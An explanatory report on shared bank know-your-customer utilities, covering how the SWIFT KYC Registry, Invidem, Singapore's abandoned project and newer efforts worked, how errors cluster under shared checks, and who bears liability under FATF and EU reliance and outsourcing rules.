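# Shared bank know-your-customer utilities, why several struggled, and what follows for vetting compute customers

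## What a shared know-your-customer utility does

Know your customer (KYC) is the banking industry's name for the checks a firm makes on who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Anti-money-laundering law requires these checks of banks, insurers, fund managers and various other firms, which European law calls obliged entities. The legal term for the checks, both at the start of a customer relationship and throughout it, is customer due diligence. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) traces that term to 2001 and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards. Each bank makes its own checks, so a company with accounts at five banks is checked five times.

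A know-your-customer (KYC) utility is a shared body that collects, and often verifies, customer information once for use by many firms. Banks, data vendors and regulators have tried to build them since about 2014, with mixed results. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, signed up thousands of banks for its registry, but Singapore's banks and their regulator gave up on a national utility before it opened. If compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, have to vet their customers, they too could each do it alone or pool the work.

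### One company at one bank

Suppose a maker of industrial pumps, registered in Sweden, wants a business account. The bank first confirms that the company exists by looking up its registered name and number, legal form, address and directors, most of which are in the public company register. It also identifies whoever will sign for the company, because the Basel Committee guidance that Better Regulation reproduces extends due diligence to people acting on the customer's behalf and to its beneficial owners.

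Identifying beneficial owners takes more work. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, so if another company holds shares in the customer, the bank must trace who owns that company. Suppose the founder's daughter has 40 percent of the pump maker and a Luxembourg holding company has the other 60. The bank learns that one investor owns 70 percent of the holding company and another owns 30. The first investor therefore indirectly owns 42 percent of the pump maker (0.7 × 0.6) and the second 18 percent. Many countries set the threshold for beneficial ownership at about a quarter of the shares. Under that rule, the daughter and the first investor are beneficial owners, and the second investor is not, unless he controls the company some other way, such as through a right to appoint the board. The bank then verifies each owner's identity from a passport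 or an electronic ID.

Next the bank asks what the account is for, how much money will pass through it, from which countries, and whether any of it will be cash. It screens the company, its directors and its owners against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons, who are people in prominent public positions and those close to them. The rules treat them as a higher corruption risk. Screening software returns possible matches, and a member of staff has to work out whether, for example, a director is the same person as a former minister with the same name.

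The bank uses all this to assign the customer a risk rating. A pump maker that sells to German waterworks will probably rate low, while one that sells through an agent in a partially sanctioned country will rate higher. The rating determines how much further evidence the bank wants, how senior the person who approves the account must be, and how soon the bank reviews the file, perhaps every year for a high-risk customer and every few years for a low-risk one. A change of owner or an unusual series of payments can bring the review forward.

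Some of these steps produce facts that every bank needs in the same form, such as the registered name, the list of directors, the shareholdings and the passport details. Other steps are judgments, most clearly the risk rating and the decision to accept the customer. Several steps combine the two. The 42 percent figure is arithmetic, but deciding whether a shareholders' agreement amounts to control takes interpretation. The company's reason for wanting the service is a fact of a sort, but it differs between a loan and a payroll account, and each bank judges for itself whether the reason is believable. Banks screen against the same sanctions list, but each decides whether to clear a doubtful match. Periodic renewal requires the same updated facts at every bank, on a timetable that each bank sets.

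In its *Supervision release 29 September 2025* (2025), Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, concluded from its observations that banks use different criteria when selecting customers. It also saw signs of "de-risking" among corporate customers, which means turning away whole classes of customer instead of managing the risk that each one presents. Finnish banks must by law offer basic services to private persons, and they rejected only about 0.8 percent of account applications from this group in 2024. Part of the variation among corporate customers may come from banks holding different information about the same company, so the finding does not isolate differences in judgment. Still, two banks could read an identical file on the pump maker and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

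### The same company at five banks

If the pump maker opens accounts at four more banks, each will ask for the registration papers, the ownership chart and the passports in its own way. When six Nordic banks set out to build a joint utility, Swedbank's *New step taken towards a common KYC infrastructure* (2018) gave a lack of standardised processes as the reason, and said it made procedures slow and complicated for customers and added administration and risk for banks. Vixio adds that many customers abandon an application partway through, so the bank loses their business and the work it has already done. If the daughter later sells her shares, all five banks need to be told, and until the last of them is, their files will show different owners.

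After its own project stopped, the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) published a question-and-answer paper, *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*. In it, ABS makes the same complaints about duplicated effort and weary customers. It adds that because every bank checks alone, a criminal can exploit one bank's ignorance of what another has learned.

Advocates of utilities often confuse these two problems. Duplication concerns facts that all five banks already have, while the information gap concerns something that only one of them found out, such as a forged invoice or an owner who turned out to be a front. A utility that holds registered facts and passports reduces the duplication but does little about the gap. To close the gap, it would have to pass on suspicions or adverse findings, which are much closer to judgments. Vixio describes utilities as a channel for such warnings. Invidem,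 the company the Nordic banks founded, offered something narrower. Its chief executive, Marit Bø Bornstein, called it "generic" KYC information in The Paypers' interview *Advancing modern financial crime prevention with KYC utilities*.

### What the utility takes over

Invidem followed the usual sequence. It likened itself to a clearing house, according to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*. It collected data from company registration offices, stock exchanges and the companies themselves, then verified, packaged and sold the data to banks. According to Bornstein's list of benefits, the customer supplies its generic data once, with periodic reviews afterwards, and can share the file with several banks or insurers. The bank receives the data in a common format, with an audit trail of how Invidem verified them.

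Storing and releasing files requires rules about who may see them. According to Treasury Today, a bank that contributes a file to SWIFT's registry still owns it and controls which other institutions can view it. A utility for ordinary companies needs similar controls, and Vixio notes that it depends on customers agreeing to put their data on a platform visible to many firms. The last step, updating, probably matters most over time, since an unmaintained file soon misleads everyone who uses it. According to SWIFT's factsheet, the registry flags important changes at the institutions a bank deals with.

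The pump maker makes one upload, keeps one ownership chart and grants five permissions. When the daughter sells her shares, the company reports the sale once and all five banks are told together. Each bank must still decide for itself whether the new owner changes its view of the customer. In a 2018 report on a blockchain prototype in Singapore, KPMG assumed that the platform would share information and the banks would continue to perform due diligence on what they took from it. The software vendor Fenergo likewise argues in *KYC Utilities* that a bank must keep the final decision on whether an applicant has passed. Fenergo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells onboarding systems to banks, but nobody running a utility seems to dispute it.

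How much work a shared utility saves is uncertain. Vixio cites a calculation by the consultancy Capgemini that shared records can save firms up to half of their KYC data-collection costs, but calls such computations tenuous. The figure also excludes time spent on ratings, doubtful matches and approvals.

Solo, an American technology company, runs a network through which banks and financial-technology firms share the results of completed checks, rather than customer files, along with lists of known bad actors (Crosman, *Solo pilots bank-fintech data sharing while Treasury watches*, August 2026). The results take the form of standardised certificates. *SOLO pilots reusable identity verification across US banks* (Kimery, 2026) describes the certificates as resting on existing US rules about reliance, which means using due diligence that another regulated firm has carried out on its own customer.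 The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network is observing the pilot (PYMNTS, *Banks Target Repeat Checks That Drive Customers Away*, 2026). A certificate could save the second bank from both collecting and verifying a customer's information. But that bank would have to trust a competitor's work, and the list of bad actors involves the kind of information that Invidem avoided by using generic data.

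### Who runs it

Invidem is a bank-owned venture that Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank founded in 2019, after the European Commission had cleared the plan (Swedbank, *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company*, 2019). Such a venture starts with its owners as customers, but competitors must agree about nearly everything before it can open.

A commercial vendor can build a utility first and seek banks' agreement later. Thomson Reuters did this, as did the data company Markit in partnership with the outsourcing firm Genpact. Solo is a current example. The vendor then has to persuade banks to join one by one, and a utility with few banks saves its members little.

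SWIFT is a third type, an existing industry network that added a registry to its services. It already connected the banks to one another. WatersTechnology's *Swift Creates KYC Utility amid Compliance Push* reports that SWIFT hosts and validates the data, while each bank is responsible for its own information. The registry began with correspondent banks, which make or receive payments on behalf of other banks, so the banks being checked were largely the same ones using the registry to check others.

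The remaining type is the state registry, such as India's central KYC registry for the whole financial sector. Free Press Journal's *Indian Banks, Insurers To Launch Unified Customer Identification System In August* describes a second version that banks and insurers would draw on with the customer's consent. A state can compel firms to take part, which no vendor can do, and it often already has the underlying records.

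Real projects can combine these types of operator. The Clarient Entity Hub joined several large banks with the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles American securities trades. Singapore's project joined banks with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, which wanted to build on a government store of personal data. According to Vixio, the consultancy McKinsey expects utilities set up by banks to do better than those set up by software companies, because most vendors cover only one function of the KYC process. It also expects utilities to do better with help from national authorities. Singapore's project had both banks and authorities behind it, but still stopped because of cost. This is only one case, but it suggests that the choice of operator matters less than McKinsey's ranking implies.

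The number of utilities matters too. Celent's *Issues with Multiple Utility Services in KYC* (2015) counted three or four that existed or were in development, and noted that all but SWIFT's offered much the same service, which recreated the duplication they were supposed to remove. Finextra's *KYC Utilities*, a later opinion piece, argues that customer files were reused less because membership was split among those first utilities. If the pump maker's five banks belong to three different utilities, it still has three files to maintain.

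### The main attempts, 2014 to 2026

The Singapore entry below relies on The Edge Markets' *MAS aborts shared 'know your customer' project*. The last dated sign of activity at Invidem is the arrival of its first client from outside the founding banks, which Constantinovici reported in April 2022 in *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. The start date for India's new version comes from *1 ਅਗਸਤ ਤੋਂ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗਾ KYC ਦਾ ਨਿਯਮ!* (2026) in the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran.

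| Date | Attempt | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2015 | SWIFT KYC Registry | Existing industry network | Over 4,500 banks joined in the first three years; 2026 membership not established |
| By January 2015 | Thomson Reuters utility | Commercial vendor | Not established |
| By January 2015 | Markit–Genpact utility | Commercial vendor | Not established |
| By January 2015 | Clarient Entity Hub | Banks with an industry network (DTCC) | Not established |
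| 2017–2018 | Singapore banking utility | Banks with the regulator | MAS announced its end in November 2018, before launch |
| 2019–2022 | Invidem, Nordic countries | Bank-owned venture | Opened September 2021; status after April 2022 not established |
| August 2026 | Solo, United States | Commercial vendor | Pilot under way in August 2026; outcome not established |
| August 2026 | India's central registry, version 2.0 | State registry | Start due 1 August 2026; whether it started not established |

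A utility described as "not established" has not necessarily failed. The Paypers' interviewer asked Bornstein why Clarient, Clipeum in France and Mansa in Africa had made no major announcements for two years. She declined to speak for them and said only that such projects are complex and take time. When the interviewer then asked why attempts to create utilities had fallen short, she replied that an established failure differs from an initiative that has yet to prove itself. She had an obvious interest in saying so. The distinction is still fair, though a working utility would normally have members to announce.

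### Five decisions for a builder

Whoever sets up such a body, for banks or for compute providers, has to settle five matters.

1. What to share, and about whom. The choice runs from registered facts to completed checks to warnings. It also covers which customers to include: Standard Chartered (2018) argued that a niche utility may suit complex, higher-risk customers with accounts at many banks better than a mass one.
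2. Who answers for a wrong check. If the utility records the wrong beneficial owner and five banks act on it, someone has to bear the consequences.
3. How to share the data lawfully. A company's file is full of personal data about its directors and owners, and the information most useful against crime is often the hardest to pass on.
4. Which standard to use. Five banks with five questionnaires must agree on one, or the utility ends up collecting five sets of answers.
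5. How to pay for it. The costs of building the platform and connecting each bank to it come early, and the savings come later, if enough banks join.

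## Choosing what to share, and how the SWIFT KYC Registry chose

A utility can pool documents, verified facts or a verdict on the customer. For the Swedish pump maker, the document might be a signed ownership declaration, the fact might be a data field showing that the first investor indirectly owns 42 percent, and the verdict might be "medium risk" or "accept". A bank saves more work if it takes facts instead of documents, or a verdict instead of facts, but it also has to trust the utility with more.

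### Documents, facts and verdicts

If the utility stores only documents, the pump maker no longer has to email the same declaration to five banks. Each bank still has to read it, trace the holding company's owners, multiply the ownership percentages and decide whether the signature is genuine. Repeating this work is tedious, but if one bank misreads the declaration, the mistake affects only that bank's file.

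If the utility supplies facts, its staff read the declaration once and enter the result in a standard field, which the five banks can load into their own systems. The banks' remaining work depends on what the utility means by "verified". Its staff may have compared the field with the customer's own declaration, which catches typing errors, or with an independent source such as the company register, which might catch a lie. A bank that can open the underlying document can repeat the check when a customer looks risky.

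Sharing a verdict on each customer would save the most work, but banks differ in how much risk they will accept. A shared rating would therefore impose one bank's tolerance on the others, or settle on an average that suits none of them. It would also make a wrongful rejection much worse for the customer, who could no longer try another bank. And since each bank would still answer to its supervisor for the outcome, a cautious bank would want to see the evidence anyway.

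The early utilities tried most of this range. *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by the central banks' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), describes several of them. Clarient linked every data element to the document supporting it and referred inconsistencies back to the customer. The Markit–Genpact service reviewed customers against a policy its subscribing banks had accepted. Thomson Reuters went further, adding public data and scoring customers by risk, while SWIFT chose to share documents and facts.

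### A bank's file in the registry

Correspondent banks need to know a good deal about the banks whose payments they handle, known as respondents. Before the registry, according to *Swift Launches KYC Registry* (Flanagan, 2014), the 7,000 correspondent banks on SWIFT had about 1.3 million relationships, each with its own exchange of documents, often every year. The average bank therefore had at least 185 relationships and sent out much the same documents each time.

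A working group of 12 large correspondent banks agreed on a "baseline", a standard set of data and documents meant to satisfy regulators in different countries. Euromoney's *Swift reveals documentation to be included on KYC register*, published before the launch, lists certificates of incorporation, banking licences and ownership declarations among the documents. The registry opened in December 2014. WatersTechnology's *Swift’s KYC Registry Goes Live* reported that more than 20 banks had joined.

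To join, a bank fills in the fields that apply to its type of institution and uploads the documents. It can have a second employee approve the entries before submitting them. Two people on SWIFT's operations team then check the file, a "four-eyes" check, and the team publishes it. Other banks still can't open the file without requesting access, which the bank that owns it can grant, refuse or later revoke. SWIFT's *Transforming KYC across your banking relationships webinar FAQs* explain that access is granted to a particular entity, so a bank can open its file to one branch of a foreign group without opening it to the rest. According to SWIFT's *KYC Registry*, a bank can also see every counterparty it has interacted with over the past 13 months.

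Banks pay nothing to contribute or share a file. An institution that wants to read the records pays a standard fee for each set, which all its staff can then use. Some institutions instead agree a fixed fee based on their size and number of SWIFT counterparties. The only burden of taking part for a small respondent bank is therefore the work of preparing its file.

### What SWIFT checks

Before the launch, SWIFT promised to check the information for accuracy, validity and completeness. In its webinar FAQs, SWIFT specifies that staff compare the data with the documents and confirm that each document meets the requirements for content, format, validity date and language.

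Suppose a bank reports that a family foundation owns 60 percent of its shares and uploads a declaration saying so. The entry passes if the two figures agree and the declaration is complete and in date. If the foundation is a front for someone under sanctions, the entry and the declaration both name the wrong owner, but they agree, so the entry can still pass. SWIFT describes no step in which its staff investigate whether such a declaration is true or ask a regulator to confirm a licence.

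SWIFT also limits its checks by language, validating only documents in English, French, Spanish and Dutch. It publishes documents in other languages without validating them, but if the bank has supplied an English translation, SWIFT validates the translation. A correspondent reading a Vietnamese bank's licence may therefore be relying on a translation that the Vietnamese bank provided.

UBS's *Are you (KYC) registered yet?* told other banks that SWIFT's validation would save them from checking the data themselves while assuring them that it was reliable. A consistency check like SWIFT's cannot guarantee that. Luc Meurant, who ran SWIFT's compliance services, was more careful, telling Euromoney that SWIFT had to make completely clear to institutions what it had and had not checked. Liability for wrong data stayed with the institutions.

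SWIFT also avoided rating risk itself. Meurant said that later versions might offer risk scores, but that third parties would have to provide them. The registry now links banks to negative news through the data company Dow Jones, and the reader has to decide whether a story matters.

One optional item, the Traffic Profile, is based on SWIFT's own data rather than the bank's statements about itself. Because SWIFT carries the payment messages, it can count how much of a bank's traffic involves higher-risk countries, and it sells the bank a summary. SWIFT (2016) presented this as a way for banks active in such countries to demonstrate their transparency. But the bank chooses who sees the profile, so it can keep an unfavorable one private, at least until someone asks for it.

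### The Wolfsberg questionnaire

A correspondent needs to know how well a respondent checks its own customers, because it handles payments for those customers without ever dealing with them. Licences and ownership charts show little about this, so for this part of the file the registry uses a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that had 13 members in 2018.

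The Wolfsberg Group called for an international due diligence registry as early as 2002, according to its 2018 guidance, *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance*. Its first questionnaire, with 27 questions, followed in 2004, and most banks eventually posted a completed copy on their websites. But as supervisors demanded more, correspondent banks wrote their own longer questionnaires, until the common one no longer gave them material information about a new respondent. Banks still filled in the common questionnaire, but also had to answer the ones their correspondents had written.

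For the new version, released in October 2017, the group merged its members' questionnaires with the question sets of two KYC utilities. It removed duplicates and questions that would only have produced documents nobody would review. It also took comments from American and British regulators, who wanted answers from each legal entity instead of one set for a whole banking group. The questions cover ownership, products, sanctions controls, transaction monitoring, staff training and audit. Many need only a yes or no, but the group kept space for free text because a bank could not meet its own due diligence requirements with yes-or-no answers alone.

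SWIFT added the questionnaire to the registry the same month and, by its own account, was the first utility to integrate it fully. SWIFT said in 2018 that this raised coverage to as much as 90 percent of the information that correspondents typically require. That figure measures information rather than effort, and the remaining tenth may well include the hardest questions. The questionnaire also has to be updated. SWIFT's *A community approach to promoting trust, transparency, and efficiency in KYC processes* (2023) announced another version, with new questions on fraud and whistleblowing, and said that SWIFT maintained the baseline with 20 financial institutions.

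A completed questionnaire is still a bank's description of itself, and the Wolfsberg Group calls it only the first step in a risk assessment. In its principles for correspondent banking, the group accepts shared utilities as a source of information, but it expects each bank to weigh the respondent's country, owners, customers and controls for itself, and normally to visit the respondent's premises (Wolfsberg Group, 2022). It also tells banks to compare what a respondent said about its controls with how those controls work in practice, which a correspondent learns largely from the payments it handles and from how the respondent answers queries about them.

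### Growth in membership

SWIFT widened the registry in stages. It first added fund distributors and custodians, mainly because customers asked for it, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift's KYC Registry Made Available for Fund Distributors, Custodians*. In September 2017 it admitted supervised financial institutions that were not connected to SWIFT. WatersTechnology's *Swift Opens KYC Registry Membership* reported that Meurant expected the broader coverage to benefit existing members. The registry had nearly 4,100 members soon afterwards, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift Eyes Industry Standard with Open KYC Registry*.

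The registry opened to companies in December 2019. Finextra's *Swift KYC Registry now open to corporates* reports that 18 corporate groups and 16 banks had tested the service, and that they had over 7,000 relationships on SWIFT between them, or nearly 400 for each corporate group. The corporate testers were multinationals like Unilever. A group needs at least one SWIFT connection to register, so the pump maker probably could not join. The latest extension, described in SWIFT's *Join the KYC Registry today*, covers brokers, asset managers, insurers and lenders already on the network. SWIFT's *KYC Registry Info sheet* (2026) gives the highest membership figure so far.

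| Date | Members | Newly eligible since the previous row | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Over 20 | Correspondent banks on SWIFT | WatersTechnology |
| January 2016 | Over 2,000 | Fund distributors and custodians | SWIFT |
| Autumn 2017 | Nearly 4,100 | Supervised institutions outside SWIFT | WatersTechnology |
| 2018 | Over 4,500 | None | SWIFT |
| May 2023 | Over 5,500 | Companies on SWIFT | SWIFT |
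| March 2026 | Over 8,000 | Other financial institutions on SWIFT | SWIFT |

SWIFT's current web page gives inconsistent figures, with over 7,700 institutions at the top and almost 6,000 in the questions further down. According to the same page, non-SWIFT users have no access, so SWIFT seems to have at least partly reversed the 2017 opening. A total of 8,000 also doesn't mean that all 7,000 correspondent banks of 2014 have joined, because it may now include insurers, brokers and manufacturers. Even so, the registry had reached the core of the market by 2018, when its members accounted for 75 percent of SWIFT's message traffic.

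### Joining the registry and relying on it

Because contributing is free, a bank can join and go on checking its counterparties as before. Some members have done more. FF News' *BNY Mellon deploys Swift's KYC Registry* reported that BNY Mellon had made the registry integral to how it takes on clients. FF News' *ING joins SWIFT's KYC Registry* reported that ING expected standardised information to become easier to retrieve. That would improve how ING collects information, but neither bank claimed to have given up its own assessment.

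The CPMI expected the same in its report, published 19 months after the launch. It recommended utilities as a way to cut the cost of due diligence, but called them "a useful starting point", since a correspondent would still have to analyse the risk and ask for whatever the standard file lacked. It also warned that if regulators left it unclear how far banks could rely on a utility, banks might keep gathering all the data themselves, and the utility would lose most of its value. This warning was a prediction about incentives. The committee described the utilities from public information and did not measure how much banks used them.

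In the second half of 2018, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed utilities about the new Wolfsberg questionnaire. Its progress report, FSB (2019), says that two major utilities had collected a few hundred completed questionnaires, only a fraction of the number of respondent banks. SWIFT's registry alone had more than 4,500 members that year, and SWIFT had said that a large number of institutions had already moved to the new questionnaire. The FSB does not name the two utilities, so SWIFT's exact completion rate can't be calculated from the survey. The survey was also early, since the Wolfsberg banks planned to finish introducing the questionnaire by the end of 2019. But it does show that utilities could have thousands of members and only a few hundred completed copies of the document that correspondents most wanted to standardise.

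SWIFT says in its webinar FAQs that even with the registry, "Bilateral exchange will not disappear", because local rules, risky customers and particular products all call for extra documents. At a workshop in Frankfurt in June 2018, utilities and banks similarly agreed that some questions are specific to a country or a bank and cannot be standardised, and that correspondents would still need supporting evidence (FSB, 2018).

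The registry has probably replaced much of the emailing and form-filling among its active members, but little of their judgment. A firmer estimate would require the number of files that banks open, or the hours they spent on a respondent before and after joining, but SWIFT's announcements give membership figures instead.

SWIFT also hoped the registry would help banks keep their correspondents, many of which were dropping respondents they found too costly or risky to check. The number of active correspondent banks nevertheless fell by 4.1 percent in 2017 and 3.4 percent in 2018, according to the FSB, though it might have fallen faster without the registry. The CPMI report had warned that utilities could not solve a problem that also involved profits and uncertainty about the rules.

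### Why it grew

Thomson Reuters opened its utility in March 2014, and Markit and Genpact opened theirs in May, both before SWIFT, so an early start does not explain the registry's growth. Four features of the registry are more plausible explanations, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A bank that is a respondent in dollars may be a correspondent in its own currency, so it can get other banks' files in return for its own. SWIFT's *A secure, global platform for sharing KYC data* describes more than 7,000 institutions as both giving and receiving. But a small bank in an emerging market may have dozens of correspondents to satisfy and few respondents to check, so it has less use for other banks' files. Meurant thought that such banks would join because they felt sidelined and wanted to show that they were "good citizens of the financial community". Companies have even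 less reason to read other members' files, yet some of them joined too. Reciprocity therefore helps explain why large banks supported the registry, but for many smaller members, keeping their accounts open was reason enough to join.

The existing network probably mattered more. SWIFT already had a contract, a secure login and an identifying code for nearly every bank it wanted to recruit, and it could send a request for access to a counterparty that was already a customer. When it opened the registry to outsiders in 2017, membership rose only from about 4,000 to nearly 4,100 in the first weeks, though that is too short a period for a fair test. But Clarient also came out of an established industry body, DTCC, and drew on DTCC's customer data, and it has shown no comparable growth. A network that connects every respondent to every correspondent may be worth more to a registry than one that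 connects securities firms to a central settlement system.

The registry's subjects are mostly regulated institutions, whose files are easier to assemble because a bank has a licence, a supervisor and a compliance department that understands the questions. Meurant also described the information as not highly sensitive. This helps explain why a registry of banks is easier to build than one of ordinary companies. It does not explain why banks chose SWIFT's, because Thomson Reuters and Markit also covered banks.

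Twelve banks could agree on the baseline because its scope was narrow, covering what they needed to know about one kind of customer for one kind of service. By SWIFT's own figures, coverage falls from 90 percent of requirements for correspondent banking to 80 percent for KYC in general. Yet membership kept rising after SWIFT admitted funds and companies, so the narrow scope explains the registry's start better than its later growth.

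The registry had all these features at once, so nobody can say how far it would have grown with only two or three of them. Most likely, a common file was feasible because the scope was narrow and the subjects were regulated, and the registry filled quickly because of SWIFT's network and because contributing was free.

### When a shared check is wrong

Suppose a company lies about who owns it, and each of three banks has a 10 percent chance of missing the lie and admitting the company. If the banks check independently, at least one admits the company 27.1 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and all three admit it only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the banks instead accept the result of a single check by a utility, which also has a 10 percent chance of missing the lie, all three admit the company 10 percent of the time and none admit it otherwise.

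The company opens 0.3 accounts on average in both cases. Sharing the check only changes how the errors cluster. The shared check is safer if one account is enough to do the damage, but separate checks are safer if the company needs several banks to move large sums, or if the authorities depend on at least one bank noticing and reporting the lie. At least one of three independent banks catches the lie 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the utility.

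These figures overstate the value of separate checks, because real banks do not err independently. They consult the same company register, receive copies of the same forged declaration and often buy screening software from the same few vendors. Suppose that 5 percent of lies would fool any bank, and that each bank independently misses about 5.3 percent of the rest, which keeps its overall chance of a miss at 10 percent. All three banks then admit the company about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as if their errors were fully independent.

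| Arrangement | At least one bank admits | All three admit | Average accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Three checks, with 5% of lies fooling everyone | 19.2% | 5.0% | 0.3 |
| One shared check | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.3 |

So a utility loses less protection than the simple calculation suggests, because some of that protection never existed. It might also do better than 10 percent if it put some of the saved labour into a more thorough check. But a fixed error rate assumes that liars do not adapt. A determined liar who has only one check to pass can study it and prepare documents to suit.

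SWIFT's registry falls between separate checks and a single shared one. Every correspondent that opens a respondent's file sees the same ownership declaration, and SWIFT's staff will have passed a false declaration if it matches the data. Each correspondent can still investigate the owner itself, but as more of them skip this step to save time, the registry gets closer to the single shared check in the bottom row of the table.

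If one correspondent bank discovers that a respondent lied about who owns it, the others may not hear about it. The file belongs to the respondent, so the correspondent cannot correct the entry. It can question the respondent or close the account. SWIFT describes automatic notices to readers when a bank updates its own data, but describes no way for one reader to warn the others.

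## Deciding who answers for a wrong check

Suppose the Luxembourg holding company behind the Swedish pump maker sends a utility a forged list of shareholders. The utility's staff accept it, and five banks open accounts for a company whose real owner is under sanctions. A supervisor that discovers this will ask the banks to explain, because anti-money-laundering law requires obliged entities, such as banks, to carry out customer due diligence, and a KYC utility usually isn't an obliged entity. The law lets a bank use someone else's work, through reliance or outsourcing, but the bank normally remains responsible for the result.

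### Reliance on another regulated firm

If the pump maker has an account at one bank and applies to a second, reliance lets the second bank accept the first bank's findings about who owns the company. The second bank may then be exempt from making its own checks at the start of the relationship, according to the Basel Committee guidance in Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party*.

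The international conditions for relying on another bank's checks come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations most countries write into their own law. Its Caribbean affiliate publishes the text as CFATF's *Recommendation 17*. A country may let a bank rely on another for three parts of due diligence: identifying the customer, identifying its beneficial owners, and understanding the purpose of the relationship. The relying bank must obtain the necessary information immediately and take adequate steps to ensure that the other bank will provide copies of the documents on request. It must also satisfy itself that the other bank is supervised and has proper due diligence and record-keeping in place. The relying bank remains ultimately responsible for the checks.

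The second bank has to hold the information anyway, so reliance mainly saves it the work of verifying that information, such as authenticating the daughter's passport or tracing the 42 percent stake through Luxembourg.

A utility has trouble meeting these conditions. FATF's interpretive note defines third parties as supervised financial institutions or designated professions, such as lawyers and accountants. Under the note, a third party will usually have its own relationship with the customer and will apply its own procedures. A typical utility has no anti-money-laundering supervisor, and its only business with the pump maker is collecting the file. The word "usually" leaves some room for a utility that has no other relationship with the customer, but the lack of a supervisor is a more serious obstacle.

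A utility can get around this by passing one bank's findings to another, much as Solo's certificates do in the United States. The second bank then relies on the first rather than on the utility. This works only if some bank has already done the check and is willing to let competitors use it. In the EU, new rules will also require a written agreement between the two firms. Five banks that all rely on one another would need 10 agreements, and 50 banks would need 1,225. A single rulebook signed by every member could presumably replace them all, and providing one would be useful even if the utility verified nothing.

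### Outsourcing to a utility

Under an outsourcing arrangement, the utility carries out checks on the bank's behalf and under its instructions. It needs no supervisor of its own, because the law treats its work as the bank's. Article 18 of the EU's Regulation 2024/1624 makes the bank "fully liable" for anything the supplier does or fails to do in connection with the outsourced tasks.

The bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts, confirm that the supplier has the necessary skills, and sign a written agreement. It must then check the supplier regularly, and more often for critical tasks. It must also be able to show the supervisor that it understands why the supplier works as it does, and that the work addresses the bank's own risks. A bank that relied on the utility's files without understanding how they were produced would fail this last requirement, even if every file were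 correct.

Article 18 also requires the supplier to apply the policies and procedures of the bank that hired it. If five banks with different policies share a utility, it could have to check the pump maker in five ways. The banks can avoid this by adopting the same policy for the shared part of the work, as subscribers to the Markit–Genpact service did. The legal form therefore pushes banks to agree on a common standard before the utility starts checking customers.

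The regulation forbids a bank from outsourcing decisions about a customer's risk profile and whether to take the customer on. The bank must also approve its own policies and criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. It must report its suspicions itself, with a narrow exception for companies in the same group. For nearly all banks, this answers part of the earlier question about what to share, since a utility may supply facts or advice but not a binding decision.

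Banks can carry out regular controls by retesting a sample of files instead of every file. Suppose five banks share 1,000 files and each retests a random 50. If two of the files contain an error that a retest would expose, a single bank has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The five banks together have about a 40 percent chance, and they do 250 retests in total, compared with 5,000 if each bank retested every file. But they benefit from one another's retests only if they share what they find.

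A bank can also use a utility as a source of information, the way it uses a company register. The bank does the check itself, comparing the customer's statements with the utility's record. SWIFT's registry seems closest to this model, since each correspondent reads the file and makes its own assessment. No legal responsibility for the check passes to the utility, so the bank has to decide whether the source is reliable enough for each customer.

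### The rules in the EU, the UK and the US

The current EU rules are in Directive 2015/849, which member states have turned into national law. Its definition of a third party, as Better Regulation reproduces it, includes obliged entities, their "member organisations or federations", and other institutions that apply consistent due diligence and have a supervisor. A bank-owned utility could argue that it is a member organisation, while a software vendor would probably have to find a supervisor first. In either case, the bank would keep final responsibility.

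*Projekt AML/TEK*, a report by Denmark's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, quotes a recital in the directive that would let firms accept customers identified elsewhere, to avoid the delay and inefficiency of repeated procedures. The recital leaves final responsibility for the checks with the firm that accepts the customer.

Regulation 2024/1624 replaces these provisions on 10 July 2027 and applies directly in every member state. Firms will then be able to rely only on other obliged entities, and no longer on member organisations or the looser category of other institutions. A European utility that is not an obliged entity will therefore have to work mainly through outsourcing, or as a source. Where reliance is allowed, the firm that did the check must supply copies of its documents within five working days. Reliance will still cover the customer's identity, its beneficial owners and the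 purpose of the relationship, but not sanctions screening, checks for politically exposed persons or ongoing monitoring.

Detailed standards are still being prepared. The European Banking Authority submitted its advice, including four draft technical standards, on 31 October 2025, according to Projective Group's *EU anti money laundering package alert EBA publishes final response*. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), opened consultations on three drafts on 9 February 2026. It had to send the final versions to the European Commission by 10 July 2026, which would give firms up to a year to adapt, according to A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers*.

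The standard on customer due diligence matters to a utility because it deals with individual items of data. In *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026), the European Banking Federation, which lobbies for banks, asked for a pragmatic approach to places of birth and multiple nationalities. Clearer required fields make it easier for a bank to show that the utility's file was complete. But AMLA's separate guidelines on reliance and outsourcing, including how the parties divide their responsibilities, are not due until 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply. Banks that want a utility ready by then will have to write their contracts before they know what supervisors expect.

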